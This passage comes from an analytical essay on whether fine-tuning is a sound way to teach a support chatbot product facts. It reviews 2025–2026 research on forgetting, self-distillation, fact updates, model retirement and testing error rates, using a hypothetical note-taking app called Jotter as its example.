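These studies use "hallucination" to mean something other than the errors Jotter wants to fix. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define it as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. An invented Excel export doesn't fit this definition if the base model invented it too, because fine-tuning didn't replace a correct answer.

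The results therefore measure a side effect of fine-tuning, not whether it worked. A model could forget what an ENEX file is and still answer every question about Jotter correctly, or it could keep all its old knowledge and go on telling customers about the Excel export.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities other than factual recall. Thinking Machines' model, for instance, lost much of its ability to follow instructions. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes research that also found damage to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. That damage would matter to a company that wants its chatbot to abstain when its confidence is low.

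### Why replaying old data helps only in part

The obvious way to protect old facts is *replay*, mixing some of the original training data into the fine-tuning data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How do language models learn facts?*, using a very small model they had trained from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer, so the researchers knew exactly which facts the model could have learned.

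Fine-tuning the model on new people caused its performance on the old ones to collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replay reduced the final loss and helped the model recover facts, but it didn't prevent the initial collapse.

Zucchet and colleagues trace this to overconfidence. As soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. Fine-tuning has to undo that confidence before the model can learn the new facts, and many old facts are damaged in the meantime. The collapse did not occur when they fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its original training. The model's accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

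In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most of the damage came late. Zucchet and colleagues' model may have been so fragile because it was tiny and had learned only biographies.

Few companies have the original training data for the model they buy. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead have the model generate the replay text. During fine-tuning, they penalise the model for changing its predictions on that text. When they taught a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, this method almost eliminated the drop in its scores on tests of science and general knowledge.

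This result is more hopeful than Zucchet and colleagues', though learning Verilog differs from learning thousands of separate facts. The method is also limited in small models that have already trained on a lot of text. These models have little spare capacity, and Marek and colleagues found that they could not learn new material without overwriting some of the old.

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to prefer replay. They show that, in a simplified one-layer model, common methods of restraining the training change how fast the model forgets but not where it ends up. Replay does change where it ends up, and even a small proportion of old data helps considerably.

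### Fifteen points on facts outside the training data

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the original experiment with newer models, Qwen 2.5 in two sizes and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on 16,000 facts, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book. The model could already recall half of these facts reliably, but not the other half. They kept a further set of facts that it could recall out of the training, to test whether it could still recall them afterwards.

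The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, learned the question format in one or two passes and got 93% of these held-out facts right. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. There was no such drop when the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training, so those facts were responsible rather than fine-tuning itself.

The table shows where the smallest model ended up under different kinds of training, including several that the researchers tried as remedies.

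| Training | New facts learned | Held-out old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Standard, known facts only | none included | 95.8% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The two larger models did somewhat better, but they still scored only 85 to 86% after standard fine-tuning, compared with 95 to 97% after training on known facts only. Accuracy fell further on facts that a model recalled less reliably. On questions that the smallest model had answered correctly only some of the time, it fell from about 64% to 43%. Details of other companies' software, such as Evernote's file format, may well belong to this group.

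LoRA gave only modest protection, since its added matrices affect answers about old facts too.

### Self-distillation

The most successful remedy, *self-distillation*, uses an earlier copy of the model as its teacher. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained the model on all 16,000 facts with a loss in two parts:

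loss = loss_task + λ × loss_distill

The first part is the usual penalty for failing to predict the training answer. The second grows as the model being trained, the student, moves away from the teacher:

loss_distill = τ² × average of Σ p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) ÷ p_student(v))

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and the average is over the positions in the training text. The number λ sets the strength of the restraint, and Kaplan and colleagues used 1. The temperature τ adjusts how concentrated both models' probabilities are on the most likely tokens before the comparison. They set it to 0.5, which concentrates the probabilities further.

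It may seem that this would stop the student from learning anything new, since the teacher doesn't know the new facts either. A small calculation shows why it need not. Suppose the question is which format Jotter exports to, and the teacher gives "Word" a probability of 0.6 and "PDF" 0.1. The training answer is "PDF". With λ and τ both equal to 1, and with this question considered alone, the total loss is lowest when

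p_student(PDF) = ½ + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55

p_student(Word) = ½ × 0.6 = 0.30

"PDF" becomes the likeliest answer, while the other answers keep their old order at half their old probability. A temperature of 0.5 changes the figures, but "PDF" still gets more than half the probability. In practice the result will be less tidy, because all the questions share the same weights. The calculation also suggests that the model gives the new fact a lower probability than it would after standard fine-tuning, so software that sometimes picks a less likely token could still produce "Word".

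In the experiment, the student learned almost as many new facts as with standard fine-tuning, and its held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below the peak. The larger models' held-out accuracy stayed at about 95%.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Held-out accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. The two methods produced about equally good answers. This test had only 229 factual questions, so each question counts for 0.4 points.

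This is the best evidence in favour of the fourth premise, at least for factual knowledge. But to use the method, a company needs control over the loss and a set of facts that the base model already knows. A service that only accepts a file of question-answer pairs may not offer that control.

### Training only the attention layers

A language model alternates between two kinds of layer. *Attention layers* move information between tokens, for instance from the name "Milan" to the place where the answer begins. *Feed-forward layers* process each token separately, and earlier research suggests that they store many of the links between names and facts.

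Kaplan and colleagues found that the smallest model could learn the question format when they trained only its attention layers. Trained this way, it kept nearly all its old facts but learned only 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers had almost the same effect on both new and old facts as standard fine-tuning.

Attention layers don't seem to offer special protection against losing old facts. When the researchers trained smaller parts of the model, the loss of old facts generally grew with the number of new facts learned. Training one part of the feed-forward layers taught the model 8.6% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 91.8%, while training another part taught it 24.2% and left accuracy at 88.3%. Restricting the training preserves old facts mainly because it prevents the model from learning new ones.

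This could suit a company that only wants to change its chatbot's tone or answer format, but it is no use for teaching the model about Jotter. Even for changes of tone, it may need adjusting. In the larger models, training all the attention layers did not prevent forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one component of those layers.

### Names that resemble other names

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes of the forgetting. The model might be learning to answer even when it lacks the knowledge, because training rewards an answer to every question. It might be running out of capacity to store facts. Or each new fact might interfere with old facts about similar things.

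To separate these, they taught the smallest model which countries some invented places were in. Some of the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both groups used the same kinds of questions and countries, and the model learned all the new facts.

Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but never by more than 4 points with random identifiers, even with a million of them. A shortage of capacity should have caused similar damage in both cases, so it is unlikely to be the main cause here.

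They then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name with random characters. Before any training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented names, which are long lists of numbers, were to those of real cities. A similarity of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts.

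| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Made from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple mathematical account of memory predicts this order. Suppose the model keeps all its facts in one large matrix and looks each one up by the representation of the name. Teaching it a new fact changes the matrix, and that changes the score of every possible answer about an old name by

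change in score = learning rate × effect of the new answer × overlap between the two names

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model slightly more likely to place Milan there, because the two names overlap. The chance of forgetting an old fact rises with the sum of the squared overlaps between its name and all the new names, and falls with the model's original confidence in the fact. Because the overlaps are squared, a million tiny ones can add up to less than a few thousand large ones.

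The evidence for interference is strong but not conclusive. All the random identifiers begin with "Loc_", so the model could have learned to give unfounded answers about similar strings while treating real names as before. The first explanation, a habit of answering without knowledge, could then still be partly right.

The two explanations have different consequences for Jotter. If fine-tuning teaches a general habit of unfounded answers, it could also encourage the model to invent features, as Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest. If the only problem is interference, preventing it would protect the model's old facts but would not stop the model from inventing the Excel export.

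### What this could mean for product names

None of these studies tested product names, so any lesson for them is an inference. If the result carries over, fine-tuning a model on the prices and limits of an app with a name like "EverNotes" might make the model less accurate about Evernote. Fine-tuning on an app with a name like "Zorvexa" would probably do less harm. Jotter falls somewhere in between, since its name is an ordinary word.

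The effect may be smaller for Jotter than in the experiment. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model thousands of new names with one fact each, whereas fine-tuning on Jotter would teach it 400 facts about one name. The damage might then be limited to what the model knows about a few similar apps. A support chatbot could tolerate some of that, but customers switching apps do ask about the other apps.

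A model can also fail to learn facts about something even if it has an unusual name. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model recalled none of the tested facts about new entities with uncommon names.

Similar names within one product could also interfere with each other. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports such interference between similar concepts when a model learns them together. In a model with eight billion weights, the interference mostly slowed learning and had little effect on the final result. A company with plans called "Jotter Team" and "Jotter Teams Plus" might therefore need longer training for the model to tell them apart.

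### Which facts and questions suffer most

The studies so far mostly treat new facts as a single group. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated them by type in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of these 2,000 and tested it on the other half.

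In some versions of the training, the researchers replaced the questions about one type of fact, such as birth years, with questions about people the model had not previously been trained on. When they replaced the birth-year questions, test accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on the other three types fell by at most about 3 points. Replacing any of the other types also cut accuracy on that type by at least half. The pattern held in the largest model they tried, which had 32 billion weights.

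These figures compare two fine-tuned models, not one model before and after fine-tuning. The second model's training never required it to recall a birth year it already knew, so some of the gap may come from a skill it never gained.

The share of unfamiliar facts within a type mattered more than their share of the whole dataset. A few unfamiliar birth years did little harm among many familiar ones, but serious harm when they were the only birth years in the training data. This is a problem for Jotter if it trains only on its own documentation, because every export format and storage limit in the data will be new to the model. To reduce the harm, it could add questions about the export formats of well-known apps that the base model already answers correctly.

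Dang and colleagues also tested tasks that require some reasoning, such as working out whether two people studied in the same field. Training on unfamiliar people in one of these tasks reduced accuracy most on that task. Surprisingly, it also reduced accuracy on simple factual questions more than on the other reasoning tasks.

Shared wording appears to be the reason. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning questions, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar words and a different meaning, but by only 6.7% on questions with different words and the same meaning. This suggests that training a model on "Does Jotter export to PDF?" would put its answer to "Does Evernote export to PDF?" especially at risk.

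Dang and colleagues found that the model also paid less attention to the person's name after learning unfamiliar facts, and relied more on the surrounding words. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zucchet and colleagues. In their experiments, attention hardly changed while the model forgot, and they reproduced the forgetting in a simple network that had no attention layers. The two teams used very different models and training texts, so both mechanisms may be real.

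Dang and colleagues' remedy is to save some familiar facts for the end of training. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on familiar facts. Mixing the same examples throughout the data worked less well. The remedy even helped with types of fact that the final examples didn't cover, so it does more than reinforce particular answers.

The damage also grows with the amount of training. In a further experiment with continued pretraining, unfamiliar birth years reduced accuracy on familiar ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. With ten times as much data, accuracy was 81.7% when all the facts were familiar and 13.0% when the birth years were unfamiliar. Dang and colleagues suspect that the damage depends on the number of updates to the weights.

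If so, the fourth premise conflicts with the second. The best methods for teaching facts expand a small set of documents into hundreds of times as much text, and training on it requires many more updates. Replay or self-distillation might limit the damage, but none of these studies combined either one with that much rewritten product documentation.

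## Keeping a fine-tuned model current as the product changes

When Jotter withdraws its offline mode, someone deletes a help page, but the fine-tuned chatbot keeps telling customers that the app works offline. The fifth premise of the case for fine-tuning is that another round of training fixes this quickly and cheaply enough.

The difficulty of an update depends on what has changed. If Jotter adds a shared calendar, the model has to learn facts about something new, which is the task most of the earlier experiments studied. If Jotter raises its export limit from 20 notes to 50, the model has to learn the new number and also stop giving the old one. If Jotter withdraws a feature, the documentation may not contain a new fact to learn, because companies often just delete the page. A company may also have to fine-tune again from the start when its product hasn't changed, because the supplier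 is retiring the base model.

*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) offers a useful standard for updates. It studies model editing, a small, targeted change to a model that corrects a particular fact, in this case the name of an outdated programming function. After a successful edit, the model gives the current function both for the code used in the edit and for other code where it used to give the old one, and it answers unrelated questions as before. By this standard, Jotter's chatbot should say there is no offline mode whether a customer mentions a plane, a tunnel or a broken router, and its answer about PDFs should stay the same.

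### Why an old answer can survive an update

If the company trains the model to answer "No" to the question "Does Jotter work offline?", the model becomes less likely to answer "Yes" to that question. The training doesn't directly make "Yes" less likely when a customer writes "I'm flying tomorrow, can I still edit my notes?"

Teaching the model about a new feature poses the familiar problem of getting a fact to carry over to other wordings. When a feature is withdrawn, the correction must also override an answer that the company itself trained into the model. If the company followed the best advice on teaching facts, it used dozens of texts about the offline mode, including some about syncing notes after a flight, and a single corrected sentence has to outweigh all of them.

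The company could instead discard the fine-tuned model and train the original base model on the new documentation. The base model never learned that Jotter had an offline mode, so it has nothing to unlearn. But it may still answer that Jotter works offline, since many note-taking apps do and the new documentation no longer mentions the subject. The company would need to add training examples about the feature's removal and keep them in every later round of training.

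Starting again also doesn't help if the base model has already learned about an old version of the product. This is likely for well-known products such as Cursor, and it could happen to Jotter too. A base model released a year after Jotter's launch may have been trained on reviews that praise the offline mode.

### A test with replaced facts

*From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) tested new and replaced facts separately. Its BLANK test has 776 encyclopedia-style documents about things the model had not learned about, some of them written after its training data ended. For the COUNTER test, the model first wrote its own account of a subject, and another model then rewrote the article with different but consistent names, dates and numbers. In one of the 252 rewritten articles, the video game *Resident Evil Village* is from Aetheris Studios instead of Capcom and came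 out in 2034 instead of 2021.

Both tests ask for single facts, for several facts at once, and for conclusions that combine facts, such as how many years separate a game from its predecessor. For COUNTER, the researchers also asked each single-fact question five times and counted a failure if the old fact appeared in any of the answers. They call this measure fail@k, with k = 5. If the old answer has a probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once is

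fail@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model gives an old answer in 5% of its replies to a question, asking once would usually miss it, and asking five times would reveal it 23% of the time. If thousands of customers asked the same question, some would get the old answer.

Their training method, GRIN, has three stages:

1. The model turns each sentence of a document into questions and answers, then trains on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
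2. With the whole document in its input, the model writes more varied questions, some of which combine several sentences, and a reference answer to each.
3. The model answers these questions eight times each without the document, and reinforcement learning compares its answers with the reference answer.

The third stage deals with a basic difficulty: if the model doesn't know a fact, all eight attempts are wrong and there is nothing good to reinforce. Hou and colleagues therefore add the reference answer to the group and give each answer a weight:

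weight = its own reward − average reward of the group

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all eight attempts fail, the reference answer gets a weight of 8/9 and each attempt gets −1/9. Training then pulls the model strongly towards the reference. Once four attempts succeed, the weight of the reference falls to 4/9, and when all eight succeed it is zero. (The actual reward also includes points for format and for similar wording.)

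The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. The supervised fine-tuning method in the table uses the same questions as GRIN but replaces GRIN's third stage with ordinary training on the reference answers. Self-Tuning is an earlier supervised method with more varied training material.

| Method | New facts: single | New facts: combined | Replaced facts: single | Replaced facts: combined | Old fact in any of five answers |
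|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 89.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.6% | 9.3% | 36.4% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| Self-Tuning | 54.5% | 7.1% | 35.1% | 30.5% | 38.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without reference answers | 5.3% | 0.2% | 23.0% | 15.8% | 24.9% |
| GRIN | 52.5% | 31.7% | 54.6% | 42.4% | 24.1% |
| Retrieval | 69.5% | 39.3% | 70.8% | 37.7% | 8.9% |
| Right document in the input | 76.5% | 36.6% | 84.1% | 45.4% | 2.5% |

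After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model gave the old fact at least once for about 40% of the questions. GRIN reduced this to 24%, so between 5% and 24% of all its replies contained the old fact, depending on whether those questions failed once each or every time. Retrieval did much better on this measure, even though the search sometimes missed the right passage.

Reinforcement learning without reference answers suppressed old facts about as well as GRIN but taught the model few new ones. It probably suppresses old facts because the model's own attempts include the old answer and the negative weight makes that answer less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning only shows the model the right answer. A company could therefore get a model that no longer quotes the old price but quotes one that never existed, so it has to measure both whether the model has stopped giving old facts and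 whether it has learned the new ones.

Supervised fine-tuning did better on replaced facts than on new ones, though the two tests use different documents and can't be compared closely. The results therefore don't show that replaced facts are harder to learn. The extra difficulty with them is that the model has also learned the old answer and may still give it.

More training did not close the gap, as Hou and colleagues trained the supervised baselines for up to 50 passes and their accuracy on COUNTER levelled off after about 15. But GRIN's advantage may depend on the model. Llama 3.2 3B still produced the old fact for 27.7% of questions after training with GRIN, and for 27.4% with Self-Tuning. Both models are small, and the researchers tested only one round of updates, whereas Jotter would need repeated rounds.

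### One update after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested repeated updates in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, training a separate LoRA for each and merging it into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats. Another used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and practical consequences.

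After the twentieth update, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. Even at 46%, a support chatbot would still get most questions about earlier updates wrong.

The researchers then taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and changed the kind of training for each part separately. The model kept 44 to 48% accuracy on the first fact when the ten later facts were taught with varied examples, but only 8 to 9% when they were taught with repeated statements. The kind of training used for the first fact made no clear difference. Correcting Jotter's export limit by training on the same sentence repeatedly could therefore damage previously correct answers about PDF export.

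Old answers also return more often after several updates. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) measured how often a small Qwen model still gave an outdated answer to a reworded question. After a single update with LoRA, it did so in 3.6% to 9.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. A related measure after continual updates was 17.1%. The paper's own method, CoRSA, reduced the single-update range to 0.03% to 2.2% and the continual-update figure to 7.7%. Better training methods help, but 7.7% is still high for a question about refunds.

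An update may be more likely to damage facts that are connected to many others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, linked Wikipedia facts that shared a subject or an object, then fine-tuned models on some of them. When a neighbouring fact was updated, the models were more likely to get a fact they had known wrong if its subject was highly connected. Updates to facts about highly connected subjects also spread errors further. In Jotter's documentation, the free plan is probably the best-connected subject, since it comes up in pages on storage, exports and sharing. If so, changing its limits would be riskier than changing a keyboard shortcut.

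These results favour retraining the original base model on the full, current documentation each time the product changes, instead of further fine-tuning the previous model on each update. This is affordable for 400 facts. But each round produces a new model, which could get any of the facts wrong, including those that haven't changed.

### Evidence from changing software libraries

Programming libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, have gone through all these changes in public. Their maintainers add and alter functions, and *deprecate* others, which means marking them as obsolete before removal. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) found that every model it tested had trouble with deprecated functions when completing code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models used them in 25 to 38% of cases across eight libraries.

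Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had been added, changed or dropped than on stable ones. The gap was widest for the latest library versions.

Telling a model which version the programmer was using did not help. Cipollone and colleagues suggest this is because training mixes texts about all the versions into one set of weights, without a way to keep them apart. When models had to write out a function's parameters from memory, roughly 6 to 14% of their answers belonged to a different version. Giving models a description of the function from the documentation raised their accuracy at completing code by 10 to 20 points.

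None of these models had special training on the latest version, so the study doesn't test fine-tuning as a remedy. But it casts doubt on the shortcut of adding "as of March 2027" to each new Jotter fact and leaving the old facts in the training data, because a model may not learn to use the fact with the latest date.

Supplying the new information with the question does not guarantee a correct answer either. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 library changes made after their models were trained, and gave each model a description of the change and the new documentation. They then ran the code from every model that had tried to follow the update. Averaged over the 11 models, the code worked for about 77% of deprecated functions with a replacement, 64% of new functions and 58% of modified ones.

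Modified functions were the hardest, probably because the name stays the same while a detail changes, so what the model learned earlier is still almost correct. Deprecated functions had an advantage because many of their replacements already existed when the models were trained. All 11 models are old, and several are very small. Still, the order of difficulty suggests that a new limit on a familiar Jotter feature may cause more trouble than an entirely new feature.

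### How many facts would be out of date

Even if every round of training worked perfectly, the model would be out of date between rounds. Suppose 20 of Jotter's 400 facts change each month and the company retrains once a quarter. The number of outdated facts then rises from zero right after training to 60 just before the next round, for an average of 30, or 7.5% of the documentation.

More generally, if r facts change per month, the company retrains every T months, and each round takes d months from collecting the documentation to releasing the model, then

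average number of outdated facts = r × (T/2 + d)

If preparing and testing each round takes two weeks, the average number of wrong facts rises from 30 to 40, or 10% of the total. If each round could be released immediately, monthly training would reduce the average to 10 and weekly training to about two. A document store that the company refreshes every day would average about a third of a wrong fact.

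The calculation assumes that each change affects a different fact. It also weights all facts equally, which probably makes fine-tuning look better than it is, because customers are likely to ask more about things that have just changed. Some outdated answers also do more harm than others. An answer that omits the new calendar may send a customer to human support, while one that still lists the offline mode may leave somebody on a plane without their notes.

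An up-to-date document store helps only if the model uses it. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) compared three ways of updating facts about 400 people, places and other subjects. The study swapped facts between subjects, so Paris might get London's population and area. With the new facts in its input, an ordinary small model answered 87.3% of questions correctly, but only 77.8% for the best-known subjects, because it sometimes fell back on what it had learned in training. Jotter should be closer to the obscure subjects, where the model scored 89.1%.

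The researchers' own method, KARLA, trains a model to query a database in the middle of its answer. After they replaced the database, the model got 96.1% of the questions right without further training. LoRA models needed hundreds of training steps to reach acceptable accuracy. That may take little time on modern hardware, so for a small product, training is unlikely to be the slow part of an update.

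### What each round of updates costs

The training is also cheap. A method like EntiGraph would generate 3.5 million words for Jotter, or very roughly 4.7 million tokens. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists training at $1.50 per million tokens for Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion weights, and $5.61 for the larger Inkling. One pass through all of Jotter's texts would cost about $7 on the first and $26 on the second, so supporters of fine-tuning can fairly say that the price of training no longer matters for a product this size.

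Reinforcement learning costs more than supervised fine-tuning because the model has to generate many answers during training. OpenAI charges for supervised fine-tuning by the number of training tokens, but its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini. A method like GRIN would also cost more, though on a small model it might still cost less than a day of an employee's time.

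Preparing the data takes more work. Somebody has to list what has changed and remove every training text that contains an outdated fact. This is harder if the texts combine facts, as they do in the best methods. If 60 of the 400 facts have changed since the last round, about 28% of the texts that combine two randomly chosen facts contain an outdated one, as do about 39% of those that combine three. It may be easier to generate all the texts again, but then someone has to check the new ones for invented features.

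Testing has to cover all 400 facts, because training can damage any of them. Asking each question in ten wordings and collecting five answers to each wording produces 20,000 answers. A model can write and grade them for a few dollars. But if the grader flags 1% of them and a person spends two minutes on each flagged answer, the review takes almost seven hours. The company also has to test for invented features, check tone and general skills, then switch customers to the new model and keep the old one ready in case something goes wrong.

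Each round of training mainly takes people's time. Weekly training would keep the average number of outdated facts at about two, but someone would have to spend a day or more on it every week. To correct a document store, a person edits the outdated page. That edit also needs checking, but it doesn't change the other pages.

A company that wants to retrain only once a quarter could list recent changes in the system prompt. With at most 60 changes of 25 words each, the list would not exceed 1,500 words. This is probably the most sensible way to run a fine-tuned support chatbot, although the model may sometimes follow its training instead of the list. The company would also be relying on the prompt for the facts the model is most likely to get wrong.

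### When the supplier retires the base model

Even a company whose product never changes may have to fine-tune again, because suppliers withdraw their models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 20,575 research papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, nearly all published since 2023. By June 2026, 71.6% of the papers relied on at least one version that its supplier had shut down or scheduled for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at least one that was already shut down.

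A fine-tuned model normally becomes unavailable when its base model is retired. LoRA cannot prevent this, because its added matrices are trained to work with one particular set of original weights. They don't have their intended effect with different weights, and they won't fit if the new model's matrices are a different size. The company can reuse its training texts and tests, but it has to repeat the training and checking on the new model.

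OpenAI gives the following timetable for the end of its fine-tuning service and of the models that customers fine-tuned most recently:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers lose the ability to start new training |
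| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions shut down, along with all fine-tuned versions |

A company that trains GPT-4.1 one last time at the start of January will be able to use the result for less than two weeks. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement, but by then customers will be unable to fine-tune it through this service. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on October 14, three months ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model longer by paying for dedicated capacity.

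In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asks whether the money spent on them was wasted. The customer paid for the models without knowing when they would expire. The training data may still be useful with another supplier.

According to *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain*, a tianpan.co blog post about the upkeep of fine-tuned models, OpenAI's stated reason for closing the service is that newer models follow instructions and formats well enough for prompts to achieve most of what fine-tuning did. That is a good reason to stop fine-tuning for tone or format, but a model that follows instructions well still can't know Jotter's export limit if it has never seen it. It should, however, be better at using documentation in its input.

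The post reports that Microsoft's Azure service guarantees generally available models for at least twelve months. Azure then ends further training of fine-tuned versions first and stops running them later, and customers may get as little as sixty days' notice. If Jotter spent three months preparing its first model, a quarter of the guaranteed period could pass before any customer used it.

Companies can protect themselves from the forced retirement of a model by using an open-weight one, meaning one whose weights they can download. No supplier can switch off a copy on the company's own hardware, and the LoRA matrices will always fit it. However, the company has to run the model itself, and the model doesn't improve after the download, while competitors move to better ones.

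The blog post sensibly suggests deciding when to give up a fine-tuned model by comparing it, on the company's own task, with the newest ordinary model and a good prompt. The fine-tuned model's advantage tends to shrink with each new release, but the cost of maintaining it does not. For Jotter, the fair comparison is with a new model given the documentation in its input.

### Replaceable modules

Some researchers try to store new knowledge separately so that a company can update it without changing the model's original weights. In *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026), each layer has two versions of its feed-forward part, one with the original weights and one that learns the new documents. A small router chooses between them for every token, and the model learns to recall a relevant passage before it answers. On a collection of about 170,000 news articles, RING was as accurate as strong retrieval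 systems and 3 to 19 times faster.

This design protects the base model's knowledge, but all the new facts still share one set of weights. If Jotter stored its documentation this way, facts about offline mode would be mixed with those about PDF export and every other feature, and would be as hard to remove as before.

Yue, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, separate the documents from each other as well. They train a small set of added weights, or module, for every document, using one paraphrase and three question-answer pairs. The base model never changes, so a company can add, replace or delete one module without retraining the rest. While the model writes an answer, the software measures its uncertainty about the next token:

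uncertainty = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), over all possible tokens v

If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a keyword search finds the documents that best match the question and the answer so far, and the software adds their modules to the model. On one set of trivia questions, a Llama model with one billion weights gave exactly the right answer 31.3% of the time with this method, compared with 21.3% with a single LoRA trained on all the documents and 28.0% with ordinary retrieval. The advantage over retrieval was smaller or absent on some of the other tests, and results from such small models are weak evidence of how a large one would perform.

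For Jotter, each help page could have its own module, so a change to the export limit would mean retraining only one. This is the best reply to the objection that every update puts all the other facts at risk. Removed features are still awkward to handle, because if the company just deletes the module about the offline mode, the base model goes back to guessing. The company needs to replace it with a module trained to state that the feature is gone.

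The software might not load that module. If the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 and "no" 0.02, the uncertainty is only 0.10, compared with 0.69 when the two are equally likely. A model that is confidently wrong about the offline mode may therefore never trigger the search. If the search does run, it has already found the help page that answers the question, and the company could have given the model that page to read.

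## Checking what a fine-tuned model has learned

Suppose a customer complains that Jotter's fine-tuned chatbot promised an offline mode two months after the company withdrew that feature. Whoever handles the complaint will want to know where the answer came from, whether another round of training would remove it, and which other product facts the model has wrong. The sixth premise of the case for fine-tuning is that someone can answer these questions, preferably before release.

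With a document store, a person could search for "offline", read the entry, see when a colleague last changed it, and correct or delete it. A second search would confirm that a deleted entry was gone. The store contains all the text about the product that the company supplies, though the model can still misread a passage or answer from its weights.

The company can't see what a fine-tuned model has learned by reading its weights. A LoRA for Jotter could contain millions of numbers, and no single number is the export limit. The company can read the training texts, but they show only what the model could have learned. Asking the model what it knows is a poor check too, because models describe themselves unreliably. The company has to use the model's answers or internal activity to work out what it learned.

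### Test questions

The simplest check is to ask the chatbot many questions and count the wrong answers. If it gets a certain kind of question wrong with probability p, the chance that n independent questions reveal no error is

(1 − p)^n

If a fine-tuned model answers n test questions without an error, the company can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 questions, that limit is 1%. A single error among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 questions without an error.

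The questions must be independent. If a test collects 50 answers about each of the 400 product facts and finds no errors, dividing 3 by 20,000 puts the error rate below 0.015%, but that bound is unreliable because answers about the same fact tend to be right or wrong together. Only 50 of the answers are about the offline mode, so even if all of them are correct, they show only that the error rate for that fact is below about 6%. If the model still gives the old answer in 5% of replies about the offline mode, there is about an 8% chance that none of the 50 contains it.

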